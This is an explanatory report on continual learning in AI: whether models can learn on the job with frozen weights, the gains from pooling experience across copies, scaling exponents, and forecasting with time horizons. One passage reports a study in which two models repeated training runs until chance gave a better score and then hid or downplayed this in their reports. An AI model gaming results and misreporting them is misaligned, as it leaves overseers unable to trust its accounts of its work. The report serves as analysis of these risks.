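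A board game provides more direct evidence about practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. Fable 5.2's weights are frozen, so its improvement must have come from information kept outside them. The results suggest that newer models make better use of experience than those in *Continual Learning Bench* did, though ten games is far less experience than six months in a job.

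Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. A fair test would give an agent and a new employee the same job for six months, and let the agent keep notes and move to each new model. If the agent kept up, AI could do whole jobs without weight updates. If it fell further behind each month, the trial should be repeated with an agent that also trained on its own work. Only an improvement in the second trial would show that the frozen weights had been the obstacle.

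### Inventing new concepts

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, thinks notes fail for a deeper reason. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text that contains nothing about linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything derived from it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and has to answer hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

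The argument depends on how a language model produces text. The model generates each token with a forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of the layers before it. The concepts of linear algebra also build on each other. A student can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A sentence from the middle of a linear algebra textbook is gibberish to a reader who knows none of these concepts. A model that knew none of them would have to make sense of the whole chain within the few layers of one pass, then do so again for the next token, because its weights would not have changed.

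A person with the same books would also be baffled at first, but after some weeks, what they learned from the early chapters would change how they read the later ones. Byrnes regards the written notes as incidental, because if the person could send them back in time, their earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

One critic replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing, because each token it writes depends on its last layer and is fed into the first layer on the next pass. A model that had partly understood matrices could write an explanation for later passes to start from. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, so the model would only be making the textbook longer. The critic admitted that current models are bad at this, but noted that the human invention of linear algebra was also slow and messy. The critic thought reinforcement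 learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to try another when one failed.

The mathematical results of 2026 refute a loose version of Byrnes's view, that frozen models can only repeat what is known. They do not test his actual claim, which is about concepts absent from training, because people had already defined the Millennium Prize problem and many of the concepts around it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees hardly any sign so far that AI systems can pose important questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, since much valuable discovery may not require a new field.

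As far as Byrnes knew, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. It would be expensive, because the developer would have to train a model from scratch and filter out much of physics, statistics and computer science as well. A cheaper version could use a textbook on an invented subject whose concepts depend on each other in a long chain. One copy of a model would get the textbook only in its context window, while another would also train on it. If the context-only copy did much worse as the chain got longer and the trained copy did not, Byrnes would probably be right about the limits of context. Understanding a new subject from a textbook is easier than inventing one, so learning the subject would be only a first step towards open-ended discovery.

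### Could AI remove the bottleneck itself?

A frozen model might also be good enough at AI research to invent better learning methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, which could be true even if further progress depends on it. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued in reply to Patel's 2025 essay that once AI could do most of the programming in AI research, progress would speed up so much that flexible learning on the job would arrive years earlier.

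Patel now largely accepts this. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, Patel thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, leading to systems at least as good as human experts in every field by 2030. AI's success in mathematics was a major reason. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because a developer can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient without needing a new theory to explain it. Much of the work is combining known ideas and testing them persistently. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Patel also cites METR's finding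 that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of its own use of AI.

Patel's view of current models has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still says that models' poor learning makes them less productive, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But Patel now expects narrow skill at AI research to produce the more general abilities that are missing. On this view, the lack of continual learning is less of a barrier to AI progress, even if it still keeps models from doing whole jobs until a person or an AI system solves the problem.

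Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with others. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

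A test by Epoch AI gives some support to Wu. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. SDPO is a form of self-distillation, so it is close to the kind of research that continual learning needs.

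GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It slowed training, and after accounting for the slowdown, the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%. The method seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid this or played it down in their reports. Owen and Bye note that the models' transcripts showed they recognised that repeating runs would inflate the results.

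Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results. The models therefore struggled to carry out a known idea, as well as to come up with new ones. A continual learning system that trained on its own judgement of what had worked would also have learned from the false successes in the misleading reports.

The study covers one invention, and its results may soon be out of date because AI is progressing quickly. It also does not show that frozen weights caused the failures. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other methods. If frozen models matched several inventions they had not seen and reported the results honestly, this would be strong evidence that AI can do this kind of research without continual learning. If they kept failing, researchers would need to compare agents that retain what they learned on earlier projects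 with agents that start fresh each time.

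## How much faster would capability grow if deployed copies pooled their experience?

Nobody seems to have measured this, because no developer yet runs thousands of copies that each learn a whole job and combine what they learn. A simple model, using figures from related experiments, suggests that pooling would bring large early gains and then slower growth, unless use rises very steeply with capability or the system also gets better at learning. Researchers disagree mainly about how AI could get better at learning. Some expect it to invent far more efficient learning methods inside a data centre and then learn most jobs within about a year. Others think it can't develop such methods without slow contact with real work.

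### Patel's argument

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that AI would gain far more than people do from learning on the job, because copies of a model could combine what each had learned. If one copy worked as a video editor and another as an accountant, every copy would soon have both sets of skills. In effect, one AI would be learning every job at once. Patel thinks such an AI might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without new algorithms, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

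A copy that runs around the clock works 8,760 hours a year, more than four full-time employees combined. Ten thousand such copies would accumulate 240,000 hours of experience in a day, or about 120 working years.

Six months later, Patel (2025) was more cautious in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Patel suggests that the benefit may follow a power law in the number of copies, in which case each tenfold increase in copies would cut errors by the same proportion.

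The two essays are easier to reconcile if we distinguish breadth from depth. A thousand copies in a thousand different jobs give a system breadth, and no person could match its range even if it did each job only competently. If all the copies do the same job, the system gains depth instead, but the power law limits how much each extra copy adds.

### A model of learning from experience

The model in this part and the next two is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a system's error rate *E* falls with its distinct experience *D* according to

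E = c · D^(−α),

where *c* is a constant and α sets how fast the system learns. A thousand times more experience multiplies the error by 1,000^(−α). If α is 0.1, the error halves. If α is 0.3, it falls to about an eighth.

A power law like this can arise when a job has a long tail of rare problems. Suppose the *k*-th most common kind of problem makes up a share of the work proportional to 1/k^(1+s). After *D* problems, the system will have met most kinds up to about k = D^(1/(1+s)). The kinds it has not met make up a share of roughly k^(−s), which equals D^(−s/(1+s)), so

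α = s/(1 + s).

If s = 1, the second most common kind of problem is a quarter as common as the first, and α is 0.5. If s = 1/9, rare problems make up much more of the work, and α is only 0.1. A longer tail therefore slows learning, but it also leaves something new for the millionth copy to find.

### When copies learn the same things

Experience counts for less when the copies keep learning the same lessons. Suppose each of *N* copies estimates something, such as how customers will react to a price rise. Each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of its random error), and any two estimates have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

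σ² (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

Independent copies would achieve the same accuracy if there were

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

of them. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 copies count as about 91.

| Number of copies | Effective number at ρ = 0.0001 | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 909 | 91 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number of copies never exceeds 1/ρ, however many are deployed. At ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.3, going from one copy to 1,000 cuts the error to about 26% of its starting level, compared with 13% if the copies' experiences did not overlap.

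This cap is too strict for rare events, because the formula assumes all the copies are estimating the same thing. A fault that turns up once in a million working days would reach some copy about every three years if there were 1,000 copies, and about every day if there were a million. If the copy that encountered the fault wrote a clear note, all the others could use it. Averaging better describes how copies would improve general habits and judgement.

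A developer could reduce the overlap by giving copies more varied work. Some evidence suggests that variety matters more than volume. *Teach and Grow* reviews a large robot experiment in which new objects and surroundings often helped more than repeated practice in the same conditions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding random ones. But different experience isn't always relevant to other copies. A copy that handles dental bills has little to teach one that repairs software, even though their experiences hardly overlap.

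### The feedback from use

A more capable system will probably get more work, and so more experience. To include this, let capability *A* be the inverse of the error rate. This has a natural meaning for long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step can get through about 69 steps half the time, and halving that chance doubles the number of steps. Leaving out constants,

A = D^α.

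Suppose that use brings in experience at the rate A^β, where β measures how strongly use responds to capability. Then

dD/dt = A^β = D^(αβ).

If αβ is below 1, the solution is

D(t) = [D₀^(1−αβ) + (1 − αβ)t]^(1/(1−αβ)),

where D₀ is the experience at the start. Experience grows ever faster in absolute terms, but more slowly than an exponential. At αβ = 1, it grows exponentially. Above 1, it grows faster than exponentially and would become infinite in a finite time, which in practice means that the system would hit some limit that the model leaves out.

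With α = 0.3 and β = 1, a 10% rise in capability brings 10% more experience per day. Capability then grows roughly as time to the power 0.43, so it takes until about the fifth year to double its level at the end of the first. Without this feedback, doubling would take until about the tenth year. The feedback speeds up growth, but growth is still far from explosive.

Exponential growth at α = 0.3 would require β to be about 3.3, so that a 10% rise in capability brought 37% more experience. At α = 0.1, the same rise would have to bring about 160% more. β might be that high for a while. A firm that won't let an agent file its taxes at a 5% error rate might let it file all of them at 0.5%. Better agents also get harder work, which may teach them more per hour. But β would fall once agents had most of the suitable work or the developer ran out of processors.

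A developer can also add copies without waiting for this feedback. If it deployed enough copies to multiply total experience by ten each year, capability would double annually at α = 0.3 and rise by 26% a year at α = 0.1. Growth would stay exponential as long as the developer could pay for the computing power and find distinct work for the copies.

### What experiments suggest about α

Most available measurements come from training models on increasing amounts of prepared data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that such results do not directly describe a deployed robot that keeps new skills and then faces another task. These measurements still give a rough idea of how quickly extra data becomes less valuable.

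For language models, early estimates of the exponents for data, model size and computation were all below 0.1. In 2022, in work on a model called Chinchilla, DeepMind fitted a later formula that adds a floor, the error that no amount of data can remove because even a perfect model could not predict every next word. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits this formula to the Chinchilla data. The fit implies a data exponent of about 0.37 for the error above the floor, although more flexible methods described the data better in the same paper.

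The floor largely explains why language models can produce both figures. Suppose a model's loss is 2.3, of which 1.9 is the floor. At α = 0.37, a thousand times more data would cut the remaining 0.4 to about 0.03, but the total would fall only to 1.93. A pure power law through those two totals would have an exponent below 0.03. The height of the floor is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, put it at 1.89 using all the data points, compared with the original estimate of 1.69.

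*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and found a mean data exponent of 0.276 across 131 sets of results. The mean was 0.389 for tasks like those in training and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. This difference matters for Patel's argument because fewer tasks will be unfamiliar to a system that pools experience from many workplaces. But the familiar and unfamiliar groups contain only 15 and 27 sets of results, and in most studies the largest dataset was only about ten times the smallest, so extending the pattern to a thousandfold increase in data is a guess.

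Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of human driving. The model's error in predicting the driver's path fell toward a fitted floor, with the error above that floor shrinking as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.4. With the largest dataset, the floor made up about 93% of the remaining error. Another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. A larger network reached the same accuracy with 63% less data, so part of the apparent floor came from the small network's limits rather than from the driving task.

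When the models steered a simulated car, they stopped improving after 256 hours of data, by which point they drove about a kilometre between failures. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that adding data eventually stopped improving simulated driving. Naumann and colleagues partly blame the training data. A model that drifts out of its lane enters situations that careful human drivers rarely get into, so the data contains few examples of how to recover. Deployed copies would supply those examples, which is a good argument for having them learn from their own work.

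The plateau is not inevitable, however. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of human driving. They counted a simulated trip as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than a human driver. Failures fell as a power law in training computation, though there were again signs of a floor. Because the added computation went to larger models as well as more data, the result doesn't isolate the value of experience.

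The table converts these exponents into the model's terms. The last two columns are calculations. Where a fit includes a floor, they apply only to the error above that floor.

| Evidence | α | Data needed to halve the error | β needed for exponential growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early language models, no floor | Under 0.1 | Over 1,000 times | Over 10 |
| Chinchilla data | 0.37 | 6.7 times | 2.7 |
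| Robots, all results | 0.28 | 12 times | 3.6 |
| Robots, familiar tasks | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 2.6 |
| Robots, unfamiliar tasks | 0.16 | 88 times | 6.5 |
| Predicting a driver's path | 0.40 | 5.8 times | 2.5 |

One system that learns from stored experience seems to do far better. In *FLEX* (2025), an agent's accuracy on its training problems rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as its library of lessons grew from 1,001 items to 1,904. Its error rate fell by more than two thirds while the library less than doubled, which implies an exponent of about 1.8. With an exponent that high, growth would be explosive even if use rose only weakly with capability. But the lessons came from the same problems the agent was tested on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

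*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, is closer to learning on the job. It gave agents at least twelve hours and plenty of feedback on each of 134 difficult tasks, such as optimising software or reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. If 100 counts as perfect, the shortfall fell from 61.0 to 48.7, which implies a power-law exponent of about 0.13 over time. This is a rough comparison, since the scores are not error rates and the fitted curves level off well before 100.

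Another *EdgeBench* experiment suggests that parallel attempts achieve less than one long run when they share nothing. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one continuous twelve-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour attempts, which used the same total time, scored 36.1. In the gravitational-wave task, only 27 of an agent's 224 submissions improved its best score noticeably, and the later improvements built on what the earlier ones had revealed. Copies that pooled their findings every few minutes might match or beat the single run, but *EdgeBench* did not test this. If each discovery depends on the last, adding copies will not speed up discovery in proportion to their number.

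### Would the leading company pull ahead?

*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that the best model will attract more users, harder work and better feedback, and so will improve faster. In the simple model, this happens only if αβ exceeds 1. Suppose αβ = 0.3 and one company starts with ten times its rival's experience, and therefore twice its capability. By the time the rival's experience has grown about twentyfold, the leader has only 1.8 times the rival's experience and 1.2 times its capability.

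That version assumes each company's use depends only on the quality of its own model. But customers compare models, and many will choose the better one even if the gap is small. Suppose the ratio of the two companies' use is the ratio of their capabilities raised to a power σ. The leader's proportional advantage in experience then grows whenever ασ is above 1. At α = 0.3, a model that is 10% more capable would need to get at least 37% more use than its rival, which seems plausible where switching is easy. A leader could therefore pull ahead even if pooled experience never produced an explosion.

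Patel's two accounts are hard to reconcile on this point. In the earlier one, Patel did not expect runaway gains for the first company to make continual learning work, because its first version would only partly succeed and others would soon copy it. Companies had also expected advantages such as user engagement and synthetic data to compound, yet the three leading companies kept overtaking each other. Patel does not explain in the later predictions why experience would be different. One possible reason is that a rival that knows how a method works can copy it, but cannot copy a year of the leader's work sessions. The rival could still recover some of that knowledge by distilling the leader's outputs.

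*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* also predicts customer lock-in. Changing providers would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement from scratch, so providers could charge more. But lock-in would also keep customers on weaker models, which would slow the leader's advance. Customers would be less locked in if the lessons were stored as written notes they could take to another provider.

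Companies would also have a reason to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June, and Patel argues that with continual learning, such a delay would lose four months of experience. If a rival had twelve months of similar experience and Anthropic had eight, then under the model, Anthropic's error rate would be 13% higher than the rival's at α = 0.3 and 4% higher at α = 0.1. A difference of that size might win customers, and a company that rushed a release to avoid falling behind would have less time for testing.

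### Making the learner more efficient

A system could also learn more from the same amount of work. In the simple model, a method that needs a thousandth of the data has the same effect as a thousand times more experience. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such methods will come first and that broad experience will follow quickly.

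It predicts three stages. First, AI matches people at AI research. Second, that leads to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while computing hardware stays nearly constant. The explosion happens inside a data centre and produces learning methods at least as sample-efficient as people, meaning that they learn at least as much from the same amount of experience. Third, AI starts to learn the thousands of jobs in the wider economy.

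The argument relies on a learning algorithm being more general than the networks it trains. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore expects a learning method developed on programming and mathematics to work in offices and factories too. Researchers could test this on very different digital tasks, such as using accounting software or playing a complicated video game, and on a few real-world ones.

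Forethought accepts that a shortage of data would slow this process. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist, so AI may be worse at using its own invention. Data quality will also be harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts, because nobody will have better examples to give it.

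Forethought replies that these delays would apply at every stage, so progress could still accelerate. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each would still be faster than the last. This depends on the percentage delay staying the same. If the first advance were on schedule but the second took twice as long and the third four times as long, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

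After that, it suggests, collecting real experience could be fast. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience within four months. At ρ = 0.01, the overlap formula reduces this to about 30 years of distinct experience, which is still most of a career. A more serious problem is that recordings of skilled workers, like recordings of careful drivers, contain few examples of how to recover from the mistakes an AI would make, so the AI would probably still need practice.

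Recent progress gives this view some support. *EdgeBench* found that, on 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, a model from April 2026 improved about eight times as much over two hours as one from September 2025. This gain came from a better model, without any pooling of job experience. But it may reflect better reasoning and tool use as much as better learning, and Forethought itself is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training from scratch has improved.

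Pooling and research could also advance together. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Kokotajlo on how this happens in *AI 2027*. The developer fine-tunes its AI weekly, then daily, on more and more experience from real jobs. Within months, more elegant methods replace this makeshift arrangement because AI has sped up the research.

### Does skill need slow contact with real problems?

Four months before Forethought's analysis, Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI could not become good at most things inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. By this reasoning, an isolated AI could keep raising its scores on its own tests without getting better at anything else.

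Reed argues first that much of the necessary data does not exist, so better sample efficiency would not help. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a funding round for a young company). Training on advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

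Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. The AI researchers would have to judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on one popular test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. A company learns whether customers want a product when they decide whether to buy it, and a simulation can give only a guess at what they would do.

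The same objection applies to the learning algorithm. Researchers need to test two algorithms on a varied set of real jobs to find out which is better at learning unfamiliar ones. Reed concludes that general superintelligence would depend on slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy.

Forethought's distinction between networks and algorithms partly answers this. Researchers do not need data on how to close a funding round to build an algorithm that could learn it, just as evolution did not need physics problems to produce brains that can learn physics. Digital tasks are also varied enough to show whether an algorithm learns only one kind of thing. Reed's point about feedback is stronger. Code and games tend to give quick, clear results, while the result of a business decision may be vague and take a year to arrive. An algorithm that learns well from quick, clear feedback could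 still learn badly from slow, vague feedback, and digital tests might not reveal that.

Pooling would help a lot with negotiation, because a thousand copies could conduct a thousand negotiations at once. But some results take time to arrive, and even a perfect learner could not learn the five-year effects of a treatment in four months. A useful experiment would be to develop a learning method using only code and mathematics, then compare how much experience it and a new employee needed to become good at sales or project management. If the method needed no more than the employee, Forethought's sequence would look much more likely.

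### Access to data, and the quality of feedback

Pooling experience requires access to other people's work. Forethought notes that many companies now choose an AI provider partly because it promises never to train on their data. A company's advantage may lie in what its employees know, and a model trained on that knowledge could expose it to competitors.

Forethought suggests two ways an AI company could persuade a firm to share its data. It could pay more than the firm would ever earn from keeping the data, perhaps in shares, or it could train a separate model that only that firm may use. The second deal seems easier to accept, but it would not pool the firm's experience with that of others, and Forethought admits that learning would be slower. Some executives may also refuse any price because they want to keep running their own business, and employees may resist training their replacements.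 Even so, Forethought expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion, because firms that refuse would struggle to compete with rivals that share their data.

Providers could also press customers to share their data. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests they might subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions and withhold the best models from those who refuse. Reed thinks organisations with valuable data have more bargaining power than they realise. An AI company that could not get the data might enter an industry itself and learn from its own operations, though this would be slow and expensive.

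Privacy is a separate problem, because customers may object to sharing records that a firm is willing to share. Forethought accepts that the law may delay some uses of customer data but doubts that this will be a major obstacle. Removing personal details works well for many lessons, and a fact about one client is usually little use to anyone else. Medicine is harder because a patient with a rare disease may be easy to identify, and that patient's record may also be the most informative.

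More data will not help much if the copies can't judge their own work accurately. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Greenblatt says that a learner's judgement of its own work has to stay reliable even while training pushes it to score well by that judgement. This is especially important when people rarely comment on the work. Pooling can average out mistakes that differ between copies, but not a mistake they all share. If every copy rates a report as good because it sounds confident, pooling their experience will reinforce confident writing.

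Mowshowitz is more optimistic because people can often divide long jobs into parts that are easy to check. Patel worried that an agent might work on a tax return for two hours before anyone could see whether it was right. Mowshowitz replies that a developer could train it on the separate steps, with clear feedback on each, and that people, too, rarely work for hours on something nobody can check. This is convincing for taxes but less so for research or management, where a project can fail even when every step looks sensible.

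### The cost of separate weights

If each customer's model learned separately, providers would lose the efficiency of serving many users with one set of weights. That efficiency gain is large because a processor has to read the weights from memory each time it generates a token, and reading them takes about as long for one user as for a thousand. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 sequences running at once to make full use of the hardware. Each token uses only some of that model's weights, so it takes many sequences to use all of them.

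A person with a private set of weights would have nobody to share this cost with. Patel roughly estimates that serving one user this way could be at least 100 times less efficient, so a task that normally costs 20 cents might cost $20. A large company with thousands of agents could fill its own batches and avoid most of the extra cost.

The estimate applies only if learning changes all of the weights. With LoRA adapters, customers can still share the main network, which costs much less. Written notes need no separate weights. Pooling also avoids the cost of separate weights, because everyone uses the same updated model. Serving costs therefore give providers a reason to pool general skills in shared weights and keep each customer's own knowledge in notes or small adapters.

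## How can this growth be forecast?

Most forecasts of AI progress rely on tests of frozen models, which can't measure how much a system improves over months in the same job. Forecasters can also fit learning curves, build models in which better AI speeds up research, track milestones, or ask experts. They often struggle to tell a one-time gain from a lasting change of pace, because the two can look much alike for the first six months. Predictions of when continual learning will arrive range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. The earliest will probably be wrong, and it is too early to judge the others.

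### Extending the time-horizon trend

To measure a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its horizon, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of about five hours.

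Extrapolation assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval. After *m* months, a horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every *d* months will be

h₀ · 2^(m/d).

Kinniment and colleagues put *d* at about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year, from 27 hours to about 270. The forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate *d*. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from 27 hours, the historical rate would give about 90 hours in a year and the 2025 rate about 180.

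In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Two months later, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Her original median was close to the 27 hours that METR reported in November, but METR had changed the tasks by then. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have become more than 60 by November. The February figure may have been too high, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or the new tasks may be harder for models than old ones of the same length.

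METR needed new tasks because its suite had relatively few that the latest models could not do, as it acknowledged in January (METR, 2026). New tasks are expensive. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this mostly casts doubt on the early part of the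 trend.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift forecast dates by only about four months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out.

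Progress on checkable tasks may also not carry over to other work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. METR's November tests included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

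*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with work inside AI companies, using figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam estimates that by September the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its real research work, and 177 times Google's. However, Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a general capability index, not from METR's tests. Comparing estimates for the same models narrows the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold.

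Even a thirtyfold gap is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of ordinary work. Naam discusses several objections, including that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Another possible cause is that real research tasks depend on a company's code, its past experiments and what colleagues want, and a new copy of a model starts without this information. If that explains much of the gap, continual learning could make AI far more useful at work while hardly changing METR's trend.

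### What a test of a fresh copy misses

Suppose a coding agent succeeds at 27-hour tasks half the time on its first day at a firm. Over six months, it saves notes on the build system, the firm's customers and its own mistakes, until it succeeds at 100-hour tasks there half the time. METR would still measure 27 hours, because it would give unrelated tasks to a copy without the notes. If the provider had instead trained the experience into the weights, METR's test would detect only the part of the improvement that helps with unfamiliar work.

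The human times have a similar limitation. The people METR timed were experts in the relevant field but new to each task. Someone who had worked on the same project for six months would finish much sooner. An agent that matches the people METR timed may therefore be far behind an employee who knows the project, and the trend doesn't show whether it is catching up.

For the same reason, *Continual Learning Exam* criticises benchmarks that score each task separately. It adds that keeping files and other work between tasks doesn't fix the problem, since an agent can pick up where it left off without having improved at the tasks.

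### A jump or a change of pace

Continual learning could raise the horizon once, by giving every new model a better way to use its experience. It could also shorten the doubling time, for example if systems that learn from research produce better research. The table starts all three cases at 27 hours. In the second column of results, continual learning immediately doubles the horizon but leaves the doubling time at 3.6 months. In the last column, it cuts the doubling time to 2.4 months.

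| Months from now | Current pace | One-time doubling | Faster pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 64 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 171 hours | 153 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 544 hours | 864 hours |
| 18 | 864 hours | 1,728 hours | 4,888 hours |
| 24 | 2,743 hours | 5,486 hours | 27,648 hours |

The one-time doubling always leaves the horizon at twice what it would have been, so it brings every later date forward by 3.6 months and no more. With the faster pace, the advantage over the current trend is about threefold after one year and tenfold after two. But the one-time doubling is ahead at first. The two cases are level when

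2^(m/2.4) = 2 · 2^(m/3.6),

which happens after 7.2 months. At six months they differ by only 12%, far less than the uncertainty in any single measurement, so a forecaster who had only the latest horizon could easily confuse them.

A series of models is more informative than a single model because, on a logarithmic scale, a one-time gain appears as a step and faster growth appears as a steeper line. The two are harder to tell apart when companies release improvements gradually. If three successive models each captured part of a one-time gain, the line would look steeper until the gain ran out.

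Forecasters are already debating a similar case, although it concerns AI's help with research more than continual learning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump when Mythos arrived, because progress stayed fast afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump.

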